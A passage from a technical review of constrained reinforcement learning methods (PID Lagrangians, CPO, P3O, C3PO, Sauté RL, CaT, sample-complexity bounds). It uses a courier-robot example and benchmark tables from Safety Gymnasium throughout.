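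Later results are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On one navigation task, PID lowered the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th percentile of cost from 64 to 83. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID with several constraints at once, using settings similar to those of Stooke and colleagues, and found that only a narrow range of settings gave fairly stable results. When several multipliers act on one policy, a change that reduces one cost can raise another.

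*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) borrows another idea from control engineering, active disturbance rejection. Its controller uses recent costs to estimate how much everything other than λ, including the agent's own learning, is changing the cost, and adjusts λ to cancel that effect. It also aims to move the cost smoothly towards the budget rather than reach it at once.

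All these controllers depend on the scale of the reward. If the courier's rewards were ten times larger, the critical price would rise from 4/3 to 13.3, and the plain method with α = 0.5 would begin with 14 fast rounds instead of two. Stooke and colleagues address this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Training on a simple navigation task then ran almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

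### Computing a new price for every update

A gradually adjusted multiplier can fall behind when an agent suddenly learns something new. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports this in a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. The primal-dual agent kept roughly to its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its constraint violations then rose sharply, faster than the multiplier could adjust.

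Their own method, constrained policy optimisation or CPO, builds the budget into each update. It starts from the advantage of an action, which is how much more total reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and then returns to its current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. The cost advantage A_c is the same comparison for cost. From experience with the current policy πₖ, CPO looks for a new policy π that solves

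maximise E[A_r(s,a)]

subject to C(πₖ) + E[A_c(s,a)]/(1−γ) ≤ d

and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

Here A_r is the reward advantage, and the averages are over states the current policy visits and actions the new policy would choose. The second line requires the new policy's predicted cost to be within budget. In the third line, D is the average over states of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The limit δ defines a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the predictions to be reliable.

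With thousands of network weights, even this problem takes too much computation to solve directly, so CPO simplifies it again. It approximates predicted reward and cost as linear functions of the change in weights, and the divergence as a quadratic function. The divergence limit then restricts the change to an ellipsoid, and the budget excludes the part of the ellipsoid on one side of a plane. With one constraint, a formula gives the best remaining change and the multiplier, which applies only to this update. CPO then checks the proposed step against the sampled data and shortens it until the predicted cost is within budget.

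Sometimes the current policy is so far over budget that no single update within the trust region can bring it back within budget. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) then takes the step that lowers cost fastest, without considering its effect on reward.

Suppose the courier's trust region lets p change by at most 0.1 per update. Starting from p = 0.1, CPO moves to 0.2, 0.3 and then 1/3, with costs of 1.6, 1.9 and 2, and stays there. Starting from p = 0.9, it lowers p by 0.1 per update and follows six over-budget policies, including the first, before it reaches 1/3. CPO therefore offers little protection during training unless the first policy is within budget.

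### How far one update can overshoot

The predicted cost can be wrong because the new policy may visit different states from the old one. Achiam and colleagues prove that if the new policy solves the problem above, then

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1−γ)².

ε is the most that the expected future cost from any state would change if the agent used the new policy for one step there and then went back to the old one.

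The proof has two steps. First, the true cost of the new policy exceeds the prediction by at most 2γε/(1−γ)² times the average total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities. Second, an average divergence of at most δ limits that distance to √(δ/2), so the excess is at most √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)². One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects the number of steps at which the policy has changed, and the other arises because a different action also changes which states come later. The courier makes one decision per trip, so γ is 0 and the true cost cannot exceed the prediction.

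The next table evaluates the bound for δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, with a cost of at most 1 per step.

| γ | 1/(1−γ)² | Overshoot allowed by the bound | Highest possible total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000,000 | 14,000 | 1,000 |

At γ = 0.99, the bound allows an overshoot larger than any cost the agent could incur, so it guarantees nothing. If ε stays the same, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 without increasing the allowed overshoot requires cutting δ about ten-thousandfold. But ε also shrinks when the two policies are close in every state, so the true overshoot can be much smaller. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would always keep the policy within budget if the starting policy were feasible and the estimates were exact. They rejected it because its steps become very small when γ is near 1.

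Their case for CPO therefore rests on experiments. They trained point, four-legged and humanoid robots on circle-running and collection tasks, with five or ten training runs per task. CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit and kept it near there, while the primal-dual method often exceeded the limit or overcorrected. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of zero kept the simple point robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward. In most of these tests, the measured cost included a safety margin equal to the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. Without the margin, CPO followed the true limit less closely.

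CPO's advantage didn't carry over fully to other tasks. When Ray and colleagues compared methods on Safety Gym in 2019, simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better. One possible reason, given in *SB-TRPO* (2025), is that requiring every update to be feasible often leaves the policy few directions to move in, and steps can shrink to almost nothing.

### Switching between reward and cost

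*CRPO* (2020), short for constraint-rectified policy optimisation, does not use a multiplier. Before each update, it estimates the policy's cost. If the cost is within the budget plus a small tolerance, it updates the policy to raise reward alone. Otherwise, it updates the policy to lower cost alone. Either kind of update can use any standard policy optimisation method. When there are several constraints, each cost update targets one that the policy is violating.

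If each update changes p by 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.1, a courier starting at p = 0.1 moves up to 0.4, where its cost is 2.2. It then steps back to 0.3, where its cost is 1.9, and keeps alternating between the two. This swing is much smaller than one between always fast and always slow, and smaller steps would reduce it further. The algorithm has no Lagrange multiplier that needs tuning or can lag behind the policy, but it still reacts only after the policy crosses the limit.

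### A fixed penalty on the excess

P3O, or penalised proximal policy optimisation, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, uses a penalty that stays fixed. For the courier, no fixed price on cost led reliably to the best policy. P3O avoids that problem by charging only for expected cost above the budget. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, write its objective as

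maximise A_r(π) − κ max(0, C(πₖ) + A_c(π) − d),

where A_r(π) and A_c(π) are the predicted changes in total reward and cost, and κ is the penalty. A limit on how far the policy can move applies as well.

The courier's penalised reward is 6 + 4p − κ max(0, 3p − 1). Up to p = 1/3, there is no penalty and reward rises with p. Beyond 1/3, the slope is 4 − 3κ, which is negative for every κ above 4/3, so any such κ makes p = 1/3 the unique best choice. With κ = 2, that policy scores 7.33, while always fast and always slow both score 6. The penalty must apply to the average cost, because a penalty of 2κ on each fast trip would again make the score a straight line in p, and the best choice would be always fast or always slow.

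Milosevic and colleagues prove the general version for problems where reward is concave and cost is convex: the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one when κ exceeds the optimal Lagrange multiplier. Nobody knows that multiplier in advance. A very large κ is likely to exceed it, but can make training erratic because the slope changes abruptly at the budget. With κ = 30, the courier's slope is 4 just below the budget and −86 just above it. If each update changed p by 0.01 times the slope, a single update from p = 0.34 would send p to 0, and the next nine would bring it back to just over 1/3. P3O's limit on each policy change reduces such jumps.

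### Finding the best policy first and fitting the network second

Zhang, Vuong and Ross's FOCOPS (2020), short for first-order constrained optimisation in policy space, starts from the same problem as CPO but avoids its expensive second-order calculations. It first ignores the network and asks which action probabilities would be best in each state. The answer has a simple form:

π*(a|s) ∝ πₖ(a|s) exp[(A_r(s,a) − νA_c(s,a))/τ],

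where ν is a price on cost and τ controls how far the policy can move. Actions that earn more than they cost at price ν become more likely. FOCOPS then trains the network to match these probabilities as closely as it can.

For the courier, the rule multiplies the odds of going fast by exp[(4 − 3ν)/τ]. Suppose p = 0.2, so the odds are 1 to 4, and τ = 4. With ν = 0, p rises to 0.40, which is over budget. With ν = 0.41, the odds double and p rises to 1/3. FOCOPS adjusts ν gradually from measured costs, as the primal-dual method does, instead of solving for this value at every update, so ν can still lag behind the value it should have.

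*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) also solves for action probabilities first and then fits a network to them, but it requires each new policy only to be closer to feasible than the last, rather than feasible at once. If each update halved the excess cost, for example, a courier robot that began by always going fast would have costs of 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, approaching the budget without a sudden change of behaviour. Mattick and colleagues argue that smaller corrections make training more stable early on, when the agent doesn't yet know where the limits are.

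The SafeMPO paper proves that this kind of gradual improvement converges to the set of feasible policies, and reports that even the simplest algorithm of this type performs as well as highly tuned constrained methods, or better. The policy can still exceed the budget before it converges, and a fitted network only approximates the calculated probabilities, so SafeMPO suits an agent that starts out over budget better than one that must never exceed it.

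### Slowing down before the limit

Multiplier methods respond to a violation after it has happened, as Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, point out. An alternative is to make the policy slow down as it approaches the budget. Barrier methods do this by subtracting a term from the objective that grows without limit as cost nears d. For the courier, one could maximise

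6 + 4p + (1/t) log(1 − 3p),

where 1 − 3p is the unused budget and a larger t means a weaker barrier. The best policy leaves 0.75/t of the budget unused. At t = 1 the courier goes fast one time in twelve. At t = 10 it does so 31% of the time and earns 7.23, still 0.1 less than it could. Raising t further moves the solution towards p = 1/3 from inside the budget, along what mathematicians call the central path. A barrier of fixed strength stops short and gives up some reward for good.

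Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, put the barrier into the trust region and leave the reward objective unchanged. When an update would use a share u of the remaining budget, their method, C-TRPO, adds a constant times −u − log(1 − u) to the measured distance between the old and new policies. That expression is 0.19 for half the remaining budget, 1.4 for 90% and infinite for all of it. The policy can therefore keep approaching the limit in ever smaller steps. If estimation errors take the policy over budget, the formula no longer applies, and C-TRPO has to lower cost without regard to reward until the policy is back within budget.

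Central Path PPO, or C3PO, approximates the same path with a simpler calculation. Let b = d − C(πₖ) be the budget that the current policy leaves unused. C3PO then solves

maximise A_r(π) − κ max(0, A_c(π) − min(b, wb)),

again with a limit on how far the policy can move. The constant w lies between 0 and 1, and Milosevic and colleagues set it to 0.05. While the policy is within budget, each update can therefore use only 5% of what is left without a penalty. If the policy goes over, b becomes negative, min(b, wb) equals b, and the rule is the same as P3O's. Setting w = 1 also gives P3O.

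A courier that starts on the slow route and uses the full 5% each time has costs of 1, 1.05, 1.0975 and so on, and needs 90 updates to reach 1.99. CPO, with steps of 0.1 in p, went from p = 0.1 to the limit in three updates.

### Does staying feasible during training lower the final reward?

Milosevic and colleagues claim that C3PO can keep an agent strictly within its budget during training without lowering its final reward, although researchers usually assume there is a tradeoff between the two.

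The claim holds for a small problem with exact calculations. The occupancy measures that satisfy Altman's linear program form a convex set, so a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. An agent that starts with any feasible policy can therefore move straight to the best one without exceeding the budget, as the courier does when p rises from 0 to 1/3. Staying feasible may take longer and reduce reward along the way, but the agent ends at the same policy.

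In the weights of a neural network, the feasible set is usually curved, and there may be no such straight path. Milosevic and colleagues argue that an agent that reaches the limit too early can get stuck in a mediocre policy, so approaching it slowly helps. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also report that training is often unstable near the limit. But *SB-TRPO* objects to CPO on the grounds that an agent may never find the better policy if feasible updates are too small or too few.

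Milosevic and colleagues tested C3PO against seven other algorithms on four running tasks and four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later suite similar to Safety Gym. They trained each agent for 10 million steps with a budget of 25 and averaged the results over five training runs. The next table compares C3PO's final policy with the highest-reward final policy among the other algorithms that finished within budget. PPO-PID is PPO with the controller of Stooke and colleagues.

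| Task | C3PO reward | C3PO cost | Best rival within budget | Its reward | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 | 15.0 | P3O | 3,122 | 21.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 | 13.3 | PPO-Lag | 3,033 | 23.2 |
| Humanoid | 5,389 | 1.2 | PPO-PID | 5,877 | 20.3 |
| Hopper | 1,674 | 9.9 | PPO-PID | 1,657 | 18.6 |
| CarButton | 2.3 | 53.4 | PPO-PID | −1.2 | 23.8 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 | 37.9 | C-TRPO | 19.3 | 23.3 |
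| RacecarCircle | 25.9 | 5.0 | CPO | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| PointPush | 4.5 | 20.2 | PPO-PID | 1.0 | 22.8 |

C3PO finished over budget on two tasks, and its cost on CarButton was more than twice the limit. It stayed within budget on the other six, and earned the most reward of any feasible method on two of them, Hopper and PointPush. On each of the remaining four, another method within budget earned more reward than C3PO, by 2.6% on Ant, 9% on Humanoid, 15% on RacecarCircle and 23% on HalfCheetah. C3PO left much of its budget unused on all four. The gaps on HalfCheetah and RacecarCircle are uncertain because C3PO's results on those tasks varied widely between runs.

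The competing methods differ from C3PO in many ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of staying feasible. P3O is a closer comparison because it has the same form as C3PO with w = 1, although its other settings may differ. On the five tasks where both finished within budget, C3PO's final reward was 2 to 3% lower than P3O's on Ant and Humanoid, slightly higher on Hopper, and much higher on RacecarCircle (25.9 against 0.9) and PointPush (4.5 against 0.7). Approaching the limit cautiously therefore doesn't always reduce reward.

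These results don't establish the claim for strict feasibility, because Milosevic and colleagues report that C3PO's policies stayed feasible for most training iterations but not all. C3PO's penalty deliberately allows unsafe policies during training. The learning curves they present as evidence that the central path improves reward are also hand-picked. Strict feasibility would also require an initial policy that is already within budget, and cost estimates accurate enough to keep every later policy within it.

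## How can an agent tell early that it is heading for a violation late?

To stay within its budget, an agent has to connect each cost with the decision that led to it. Suppose each of the courier's trips takes 500 steps, and at step 50 the robot reaches a junction where it turns towards either the square or the back street. The turn itself incurs no cost, but it determines the cost of the trip. On the fast route, the lane to the square has no side exits, and the four close passes come at around step 450. On the slow route, the one close pass comes at around step 150.

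The robot therefore needs a cost critic to estimate the cost still to come. At the junction, an accurate critic gives 4 for the turn towards the square and 1 for the other turn.

### Learning a critic from successive estimates

One way to train a critic is to wait until the trip ends and record how much cost followed each state. This is correct on average but noisy, because every chance event in the rest of the trip affects the record. Most critics instead learn from their own next estimate, a method known as temporal-difference learning:

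V(s) ← c + V(s′).

V(s) is the estimated cost from state s onward, c is the cost of the current step, and s′ is the next state. With a discount factor γ, γV(s′) replaces V(s′).

Suppose the critic's estimates all start at zero, and the robot updates the estimate for each state as it leaves that state. After the first trip through the square, only the states right beside the close passes have estimates above zero. Each further trip extends the nonzero estimates back one more step, so the robot needs about 400 trips, with about 1,600 close passes, before the estimate at the junction changes. An agent that stores its experience and repeats the updates needs fewer trips.

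Estimates that span several steps also speed this up. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) add up the observed costs of the next n steps and use the critic only to estimate the costs after that. They average the results for different values of n within a ten-step window. Their critic also takes the time step as an input, because the remaining cost in a fixed-length episode depends on how many steps are left.

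An estimate computed from another estimate also contains that estimate's errors. If every update underestimates the cost by 0.01, the errors add up to 4 over the 400 steps between the junction and the square, and the critic predicts no cost for the fast route. In general, errors of e per step in the same direction can grow to eH over H steps, or to e/(1−γ) with discounting, while random errors partly cancel. A policy optimised for low predicted cost also tends to choose actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

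Discounting limits the build-up of errors but also shrinks distant costs. At γ = 0.99, the same errors add up to just under 1 at the junction, while the four close passes in the square count for only 0.07. The slow route's one close pass, 100 steps away, counts for 0.37. Even a perfect discounted critic would therefore rate the fast route as safer.

### Predicting how an update changes total cost

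CPO and many later methods rely on discounted estimates to predict a new policy's cost, but Dai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks limit the undiscounted total.

One experiment tested the standard estimate on a very simple task, in which an agent moves along a line for 100 steps and incurs a cost that depends on its position. After each small policy update, the experiment compared the predicted change in total cost with the true change. The relative error is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true change. The standard estimate produced errors above 1.0, which is worse than always predicting "no change", since that would score exactly 1. For example, if an update moved the courier from p = 0.1 to p = 0.2, its expected cost would rise from 1.3 to 1.6, and an error above 1 would mean a prediction below 1.3 or above 1.9.

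Their replacement uses the gradient of the undiscounted total:

C(θ + Δ) ≈ C(θ) + Δ · ∇C(θ),

where θ stands for the policy's weights and Δ for the change in them. The gradient ∇C comes from following the effects of a small change through the episode. New weights alter the first action, which alters the second state, which alters the second action, and so on. The error is at most half the squared size of the update times the maximum curvature of C nearby, so halving the update cuts the bound to about a quarter. The bound has no factor of 1/(1−γ)², although a long episode can still increase the curvature, because an early change affects many later states.

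The method used to calculate the gradient matters. Dai and colleagues compared theirs with a common alternative that uses only sampled actions and total costs, without knowing how actions change later states. The table gives average relative errors on the line task for one update size.

| Episode length in steps | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled gradient | 0.34 | 0.89 | 3.1 | 15 | 36 | 65 |
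| Gradient through the dynamics | 0.0081 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |

The algorithm built on this estimate, constrained gradient-based policy optimisation (CGPO), chooses each update much as CPO does. It shrinks the largest allowed update by 20% when prediction errors are large relative to the distance from the budget, and enlarges it by 25% when predictions are accurate.

On four simulated control tasks of 200 to 300 steps, 4% to 14% of CGPO's updates near the limit led to a violation. For CPO, the range was 6% to 31% on the three tasks where it found a good feasible policy. An accurate gradient alone was not enough. When Dai and colleagues combined a similar gradient calculation with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, 46% to 66% of updates near the limit led to a violation, because the multiplier still reacted late.

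The method requires a simulator that can compute how a small change in an action changes the next state. Errors were larger where the simulator did this poorly, as on a running task. One can instead train a world model, a network that predicts the next state, reward and cost, and take gradients through that. This worked on two further tasks but needed extra computation. The four main tasks also had smooth costs, such as speed or squared distance. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when a robot passes someone too closely has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a designer would first have to replace it with a smoother cost.

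CGPO still needs a cost critic because gradients can vanish or explode over long episodes. It computes gradients over ten steps at a time and uses the critic for the rest of the episode.

### How far ahead should a critic look?

A critic can also predict whether a failure will happen soon, which is easier than predicting how much cost is still to come. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a walking robot would get through the next H steps without a failure such as a fall. This H-step window moves forward as the robot walks. Checking only the next step can miss the danger, because a scuffed foot may do no immediate harm but leave the robot unable to recover several steps later.

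Ju and colleagues label each state in recorded runs as safe if no failure followed within H steps and unsafe otherwise, giving less weight to failures further ahead. Failures become rare as the robot improves, so they store unsafe examples separately and draw 80% of each training batch from them. They train five networks to predict safety and give more weight to the pessimistic predictions. If an action would lower predicted safety too much, a filter adjusts the action slightly.

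Ju and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with random errors in its actions and sudden pushes. They compared windows of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, at 50 steps per second. The 25-step window, half a second, was the most consistent, with the best or nearly the best success rate in most conditions. It also earned more reward than the 50-step window, which made the filter intervene too often, lowering reward and sometimes making falls more likely. With a one-step window, the robot failed more often under strong disturbances.

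Their explanation is that longer predictions are harder to learn. Whether a robot falls within a second depends on pushes and footholds it has not yet encountered, so the labels are noisier and the critic is more likely to fit peculiarities of the training ground. It then predicts danger too often on new ground. The labelling may also contribute, because each fall marks the preceding H states as unsafe, and a longer window includes more states from which a better action would have saved the robot. The experiment shows the pattern over five training runs but does not separate these causes.

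On average, the critic predicted failures 30 steps ahead on flat ground and 25 on uneven ground. A predictor modelled on SafeFall, an earlier method that labels only the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe, predicted them 12 and 17 steps ahead. The critic's overall accuracy was modest, at 62% on flat ground and 58% on uneven ground, and similar to the other predictor's.

The prediction window has to be long enough to include the last decision that can still prevent the violation. Half a second is enough for a robot that can prevent it by placing its next foot differently, but not for the courier at the junction, 400 steps before the square. In some tasks, that decision comes too early for a critic to reliably predict the violation.

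### Adding the remaining budget to the state

A critic whose input covers only the robot's surroundings also can't account for how much of the budget the robot has used. Under an almost-sure limit, two couriers in the same place may need to act differently if one has already passed people too closely twice and the other never has.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at z₀ = d, and after each step

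zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ,

where γ is the discount factor for cost. Without discounting, this is ordinary subtraction. With discounting, the division expresses what is left in terms of the next step's costs, which count for less. The table traces a shortened trip on the fast route with a budget of 2.

| Step | Cost | Budget left, γ = 1 | Budget left, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.22 |
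| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −0.62 |
| 5 | 1 | −2 | −1.80 |

The agent receives its ordinary reward while z is at least zero, and a fixed penalty n at every step instead once z is negative. An infinite penalty would enforce the almost-sure limit, and a large finite one approximates it. The result is an ordinary MDP, so any standard algorithm can solve it without a multiplier or a separate cost critic. Sootla and colleagues implement this as a wrapper around the environment.

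In the Sauté paper's pendulum tests, every evaluated Sauté episode stayed within budget, while some episodes with CPO and the multiplier methods exceeded it. A few Sauté episodes still broke the limit on a harder Safety Gym task, and the method has scored poorly on later benchmarks.

When z was removed from the state, the agent left much of its budget unused on a double pendulum task and performed worse, because its state no longer showed how much remained. The removal made little difference on a simpler pendulum task, where all episodes started in almost the same position and so costs built up in much the same way each time.

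Since the budget is the starting value of z, one policy can work for several budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, then tested it at 40 and 80. It stayed within the limit more reliably than policies trained only with a budget of 60.

The critic still has to learn about late violations through the same chain of estimates, because the penalty applies only once the budget has run out. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but values of 10,000 and above produced new failures, probably for numerical reasons. Each additional constraint adds a variable to the state, and the method does not prevent violations during training. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies the general idea to tasks that never end.

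### Losing future reward after a violation

Another way to make late violations matter early is to let them reduce all the reward that follows. The ordinary reward critic then carries the loss back to earlier decisions. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "constraints as terminations", give each violation a probability δ of ending the agent's future reward:

δ = maxᵢ pᵢ min(1, vᵢ/vᵢᵐᵃˣ).

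Here vᵢ is the amount by which the agent exceeds limit i, vᵢᵐᵃˣ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and pᵢ is the highest probability the designer allows for that limit. If a joint exceeds its torque limit by 1 unit, vᵢᵐᵃˣ is 2 and pᵢ is 0.25, then δ is 0.125, and the agent loses an eighth of its current and future reward in expectation. The simulated robot keeps moving, so it can learn to recover. Rewards must not be negative, or the agent could gain by ending them.

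Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 limits and found that losing future reward gradually was essential. When any violation ended all future reward, the robot learned nothing, probably because early in training it was always breaking some limit and so never received useful feedback. With CaT, it learned to walk and exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time. A version of P3O exceeded them 8% of the time and earned less reward. For most limits, Chane-Sane and colleagues raised pᵢ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, but they kept it at 1 for collisions and foot forces.

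On a real robot crossing stairs, a slope and a platform, the trained policies succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limits 0.5% of the time. Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* to limit the force of a robot's feet on the ground. They report that limits placed on a policy for basic movements still held when a second policy used those movements to reach a target.

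### What the loss of future reward measures

CaT has no cost budget for the episode, so it is not obvious what constrained problem it solves. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) answers this for a general class of such methods. Let q = 1 − δ be the probability of continuing after a given action. Both the reward and the discount factor are multiplied by q, so violations shorten the horizon. At γ = 0.99, an agent with q = 0.9 at every step has an effective discount factor of 0.891, and its horizon falls from about 100 steps to about nine.

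They prove that this corresponds to a limit on the probability of "surviving" until the random stopping time that discounting implies. Survival is a term in the calculation, and the robot may be physically unharmed when it ends. With a fixed Lagrange multiplier, the limit adds a constant to the reward at every step the agent survives. A reward of the form "1 minus effort" already contains such a constant, so training may not need a multiplier.

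The survival probability does not generally determine total cost. Suppose q = exp(−kc), where c is the cost of a step and k sets the strength of the effect. If G is the total cost up to the random stopping time, the average of G is the usual discounted cost, but the survival probability is the average of exp(−kG). With k = 0.1, very different policies can have the same survival probability:

| Cost up to the stopping time | Survival probability | Average cost |
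|---|---|---|
| 1 in every run | 0.905 | 1 |
| 100 in 9.5% of runs, otherwise 0 | 0.905 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 in 9.5% of runs, otherwise 0 | 0.905 | 95 |

Once a run has cost 100, almost no future reward is left to lose, so further violations hardly count.

The two measures do agree if costs follow an exponential distribution, where G is at least b with probability exp(−b/τ) for every b. The average cost is then τ and the survival probability is 1/(1 + kτ), so each determines the other. With a budget of 25 and k = 0.1, keeping the survival probability at or above 0.286 keeps the average cost within budget.

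Milosevic and colleagues checked this condition on Safety Gymnasium, using policies trained without constraints. Ant and HalfCheetah came closest to meeting it. On CarButton, the probability fell at an exponential rate but from the wrong starting level, and one of their algorithms either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. The PointGoal results were less clear, since neither of their algorithms was within the cost limit after a million steps, but one averaged a cost of 23.3 after three million. Because the check uses unconstrained policies, it may not describe the distribution of costs once training has changed the agent's behaviour.

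The approach suits physical limits better than budgets such as fuel, because exceeding a safe force does not use up an allowance. In a simulation of a walking human with 90 muscles, the agent's gait matched human data for 63% of the gait cycle, compared with 65% for a specialised method, and the agent reached its best result after 21 million steps instead of 90 million. With fuel, a continuation probability based only on the current state and action treats a full tank and an empty one alike unless the state includes how much fuel is left.

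## How much experience does it take to learn a policy that keeps the constraint?

On a real robot, every training episode takes time and may do damage. A method's sample complexity is the number of episodes it needs to find, with high probability, a policy that meets a given standard. Here the standard is either relaxed feasibility, which allows an error of ε in both reward and cost, or strict feasibility, which allows that error only in reward.

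Estimating a route's expected cost accurately takes many trips because random errors average out slowly. If the cost of a trip had a standard deviation of 1, the average over n trips would typically be off by 1/√n. The courier would need about 100 trips to know the expected cost to within 0.1, and 10,000 to know it to within 0.01.

### Bounds for small problems

For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs about

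SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility, and

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes for strict feasibility,

where ζ is the Slater constant. Reward and cost lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and the formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

In the relaxed bound, two factors of H come from the range of an episode's total, which can be as large as H. The third is there because the environment may behave differently at each step, so the agent must learn SAH sets of transition probabilities.

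With 20 states, 4 actions, 50 steps and an error of ε = 1, relaxed feasibility takes 80 × 125,000 = 10 million episodes. Strict feasibility takes (H/ζ)² times as many. With a Slater constant of ζ = 5, that is 100 times as many, or a billion episodes. The next table gives the number of episodes for other horizons, errors and Slater constants.

| H | ε | ζ | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
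|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 50 | 0.5 | 5 | 40 million | 4 billion |
| 50 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 million | 4 billion |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 80 million | 32 billion |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 20 million | 2 billion |

In the last row, the allowed error and the Slater constant grow with the horizon, and doubling all three doubles the number of episodes. If the error and the Slater constant stayed fixed, a long horizon would require many more episodes.

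Apart from constants and logarithms, no method can improve on these bounds for every problem of a given size. The relaxed bound equals the known lower bound for ordinary MDPs, so a constraint that the agent may slightly exceed adds little to the experience it needs. The lower bound for strict feasibility comes from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022), which studies an easier setting where the learner has a simulator and can sample the next state from any state and action. Even there, strict feasibility takes about SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples, compared with SA/((1−γ)³ε²) for relaxed feasibility. This was the first proof that zero violation is inherently harder to learn. The lower bound also applies to an agent that has to learn by acting, because a learner with a simulator could use it to run such an agent.

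### How the algorithm works

Liu and colleagues' algorithm estimates a model of the environment by counting how often each action led to each next state.

1. The algorithm adds a bonus to the reward of each action and subtracts a similar bonus from its cost. Bonuses are larger for actions the agent has rarely tried, so the agent has a reason to try them.
2. It shifts the budget, to d + ε/2 for relaxed feasibility or to d − Δ for strict feasibility, where Δ is a small safety margin.
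3. It runs the primal-dual method inside the model, planning backwards from the last step at each price λ. This produces a mixture policy without using any new experience.
4. The agent runs that mixture for one episode and records what happened.
5. If the number of visits to some action in some state at some step has doubled, the algorithm re-estimates the model from the data collected since the last update.

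After K episodes, it returns a mixture of all the policies it ran.

The bonus for an action is

c₁√(vL/N) + c₂HL/N,

where N is the number of visits counted in the current estimate, v is the variance of the estimated value of the next state, and L is a logarithmic factor. The bonus shrinks as N grows.

The algorithm chooses its policies using the model, so errors in the model are related to errors in the policies' estimated values. The proof accounts for this by covering every possible history of model updates. Waiting for visits to double before each update keeps the number of histories small enough for the proof, because 10 million episodes then allow only about 23 updates for each action, state and step.

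The constants that the bounds leave out are large. In the proof, c₁ is about 51 and c₂ about 60, and L is about 53 for 95% confidence over 10 million episodes. The second term alone stays above H, the largest possible total, until an action has about 3,200 visits. The computation is heavy too. In the example, the formula for planning rounds per mixture gives about 6 million for relaxed feasibility and 25 million for strict feasibility, again without constants. Liu and colleagues report no experiments, so the result describes how the difficulty grows, not a practical way to train a robot.

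### Why a narrow feasible region and a long horizon multiply the price

For strict feasibility, the margin Δ must cover the error in the agent's cost estimates. A wide margin would do this easily but reduce reward, and the Slater constant determines by how much.

Suppose the agent follows the best feasible policy with probability 1 − Δ/ζ and the lowest-cost policy otherwise. The first costs at most d and the second costs d − ζ, so the mixture costs at most

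(1 − Δ/ζ)d + (Δ/ζ)(d − ζ) = d − Δ.

It therefore meets the tighter budget. Its reward is lower by at most HΔ/ζ, because the two policies' rewards differ by at most H. To keep this loss within ε/2, the algorithm sets

Δ = ζε/(2H).

In the example, Δ is 0.05. After K episodes, the average error in estimated cost is about √(SAH³/K), which must be smaller than Δ. Solving for K gives SAH³/Δ², which is proportional to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). For relaxed feasibility, an error of about 0.5 is small enough, because the policy may exceed the budget by ε = 1. The strict standard requires estimates ten times as precise, which takes 100 times as many episodes.

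The relaxed bound doesn't contain ζ because raising the budget by ε/2 creates some room for manoeuvre even when the original problem has none.

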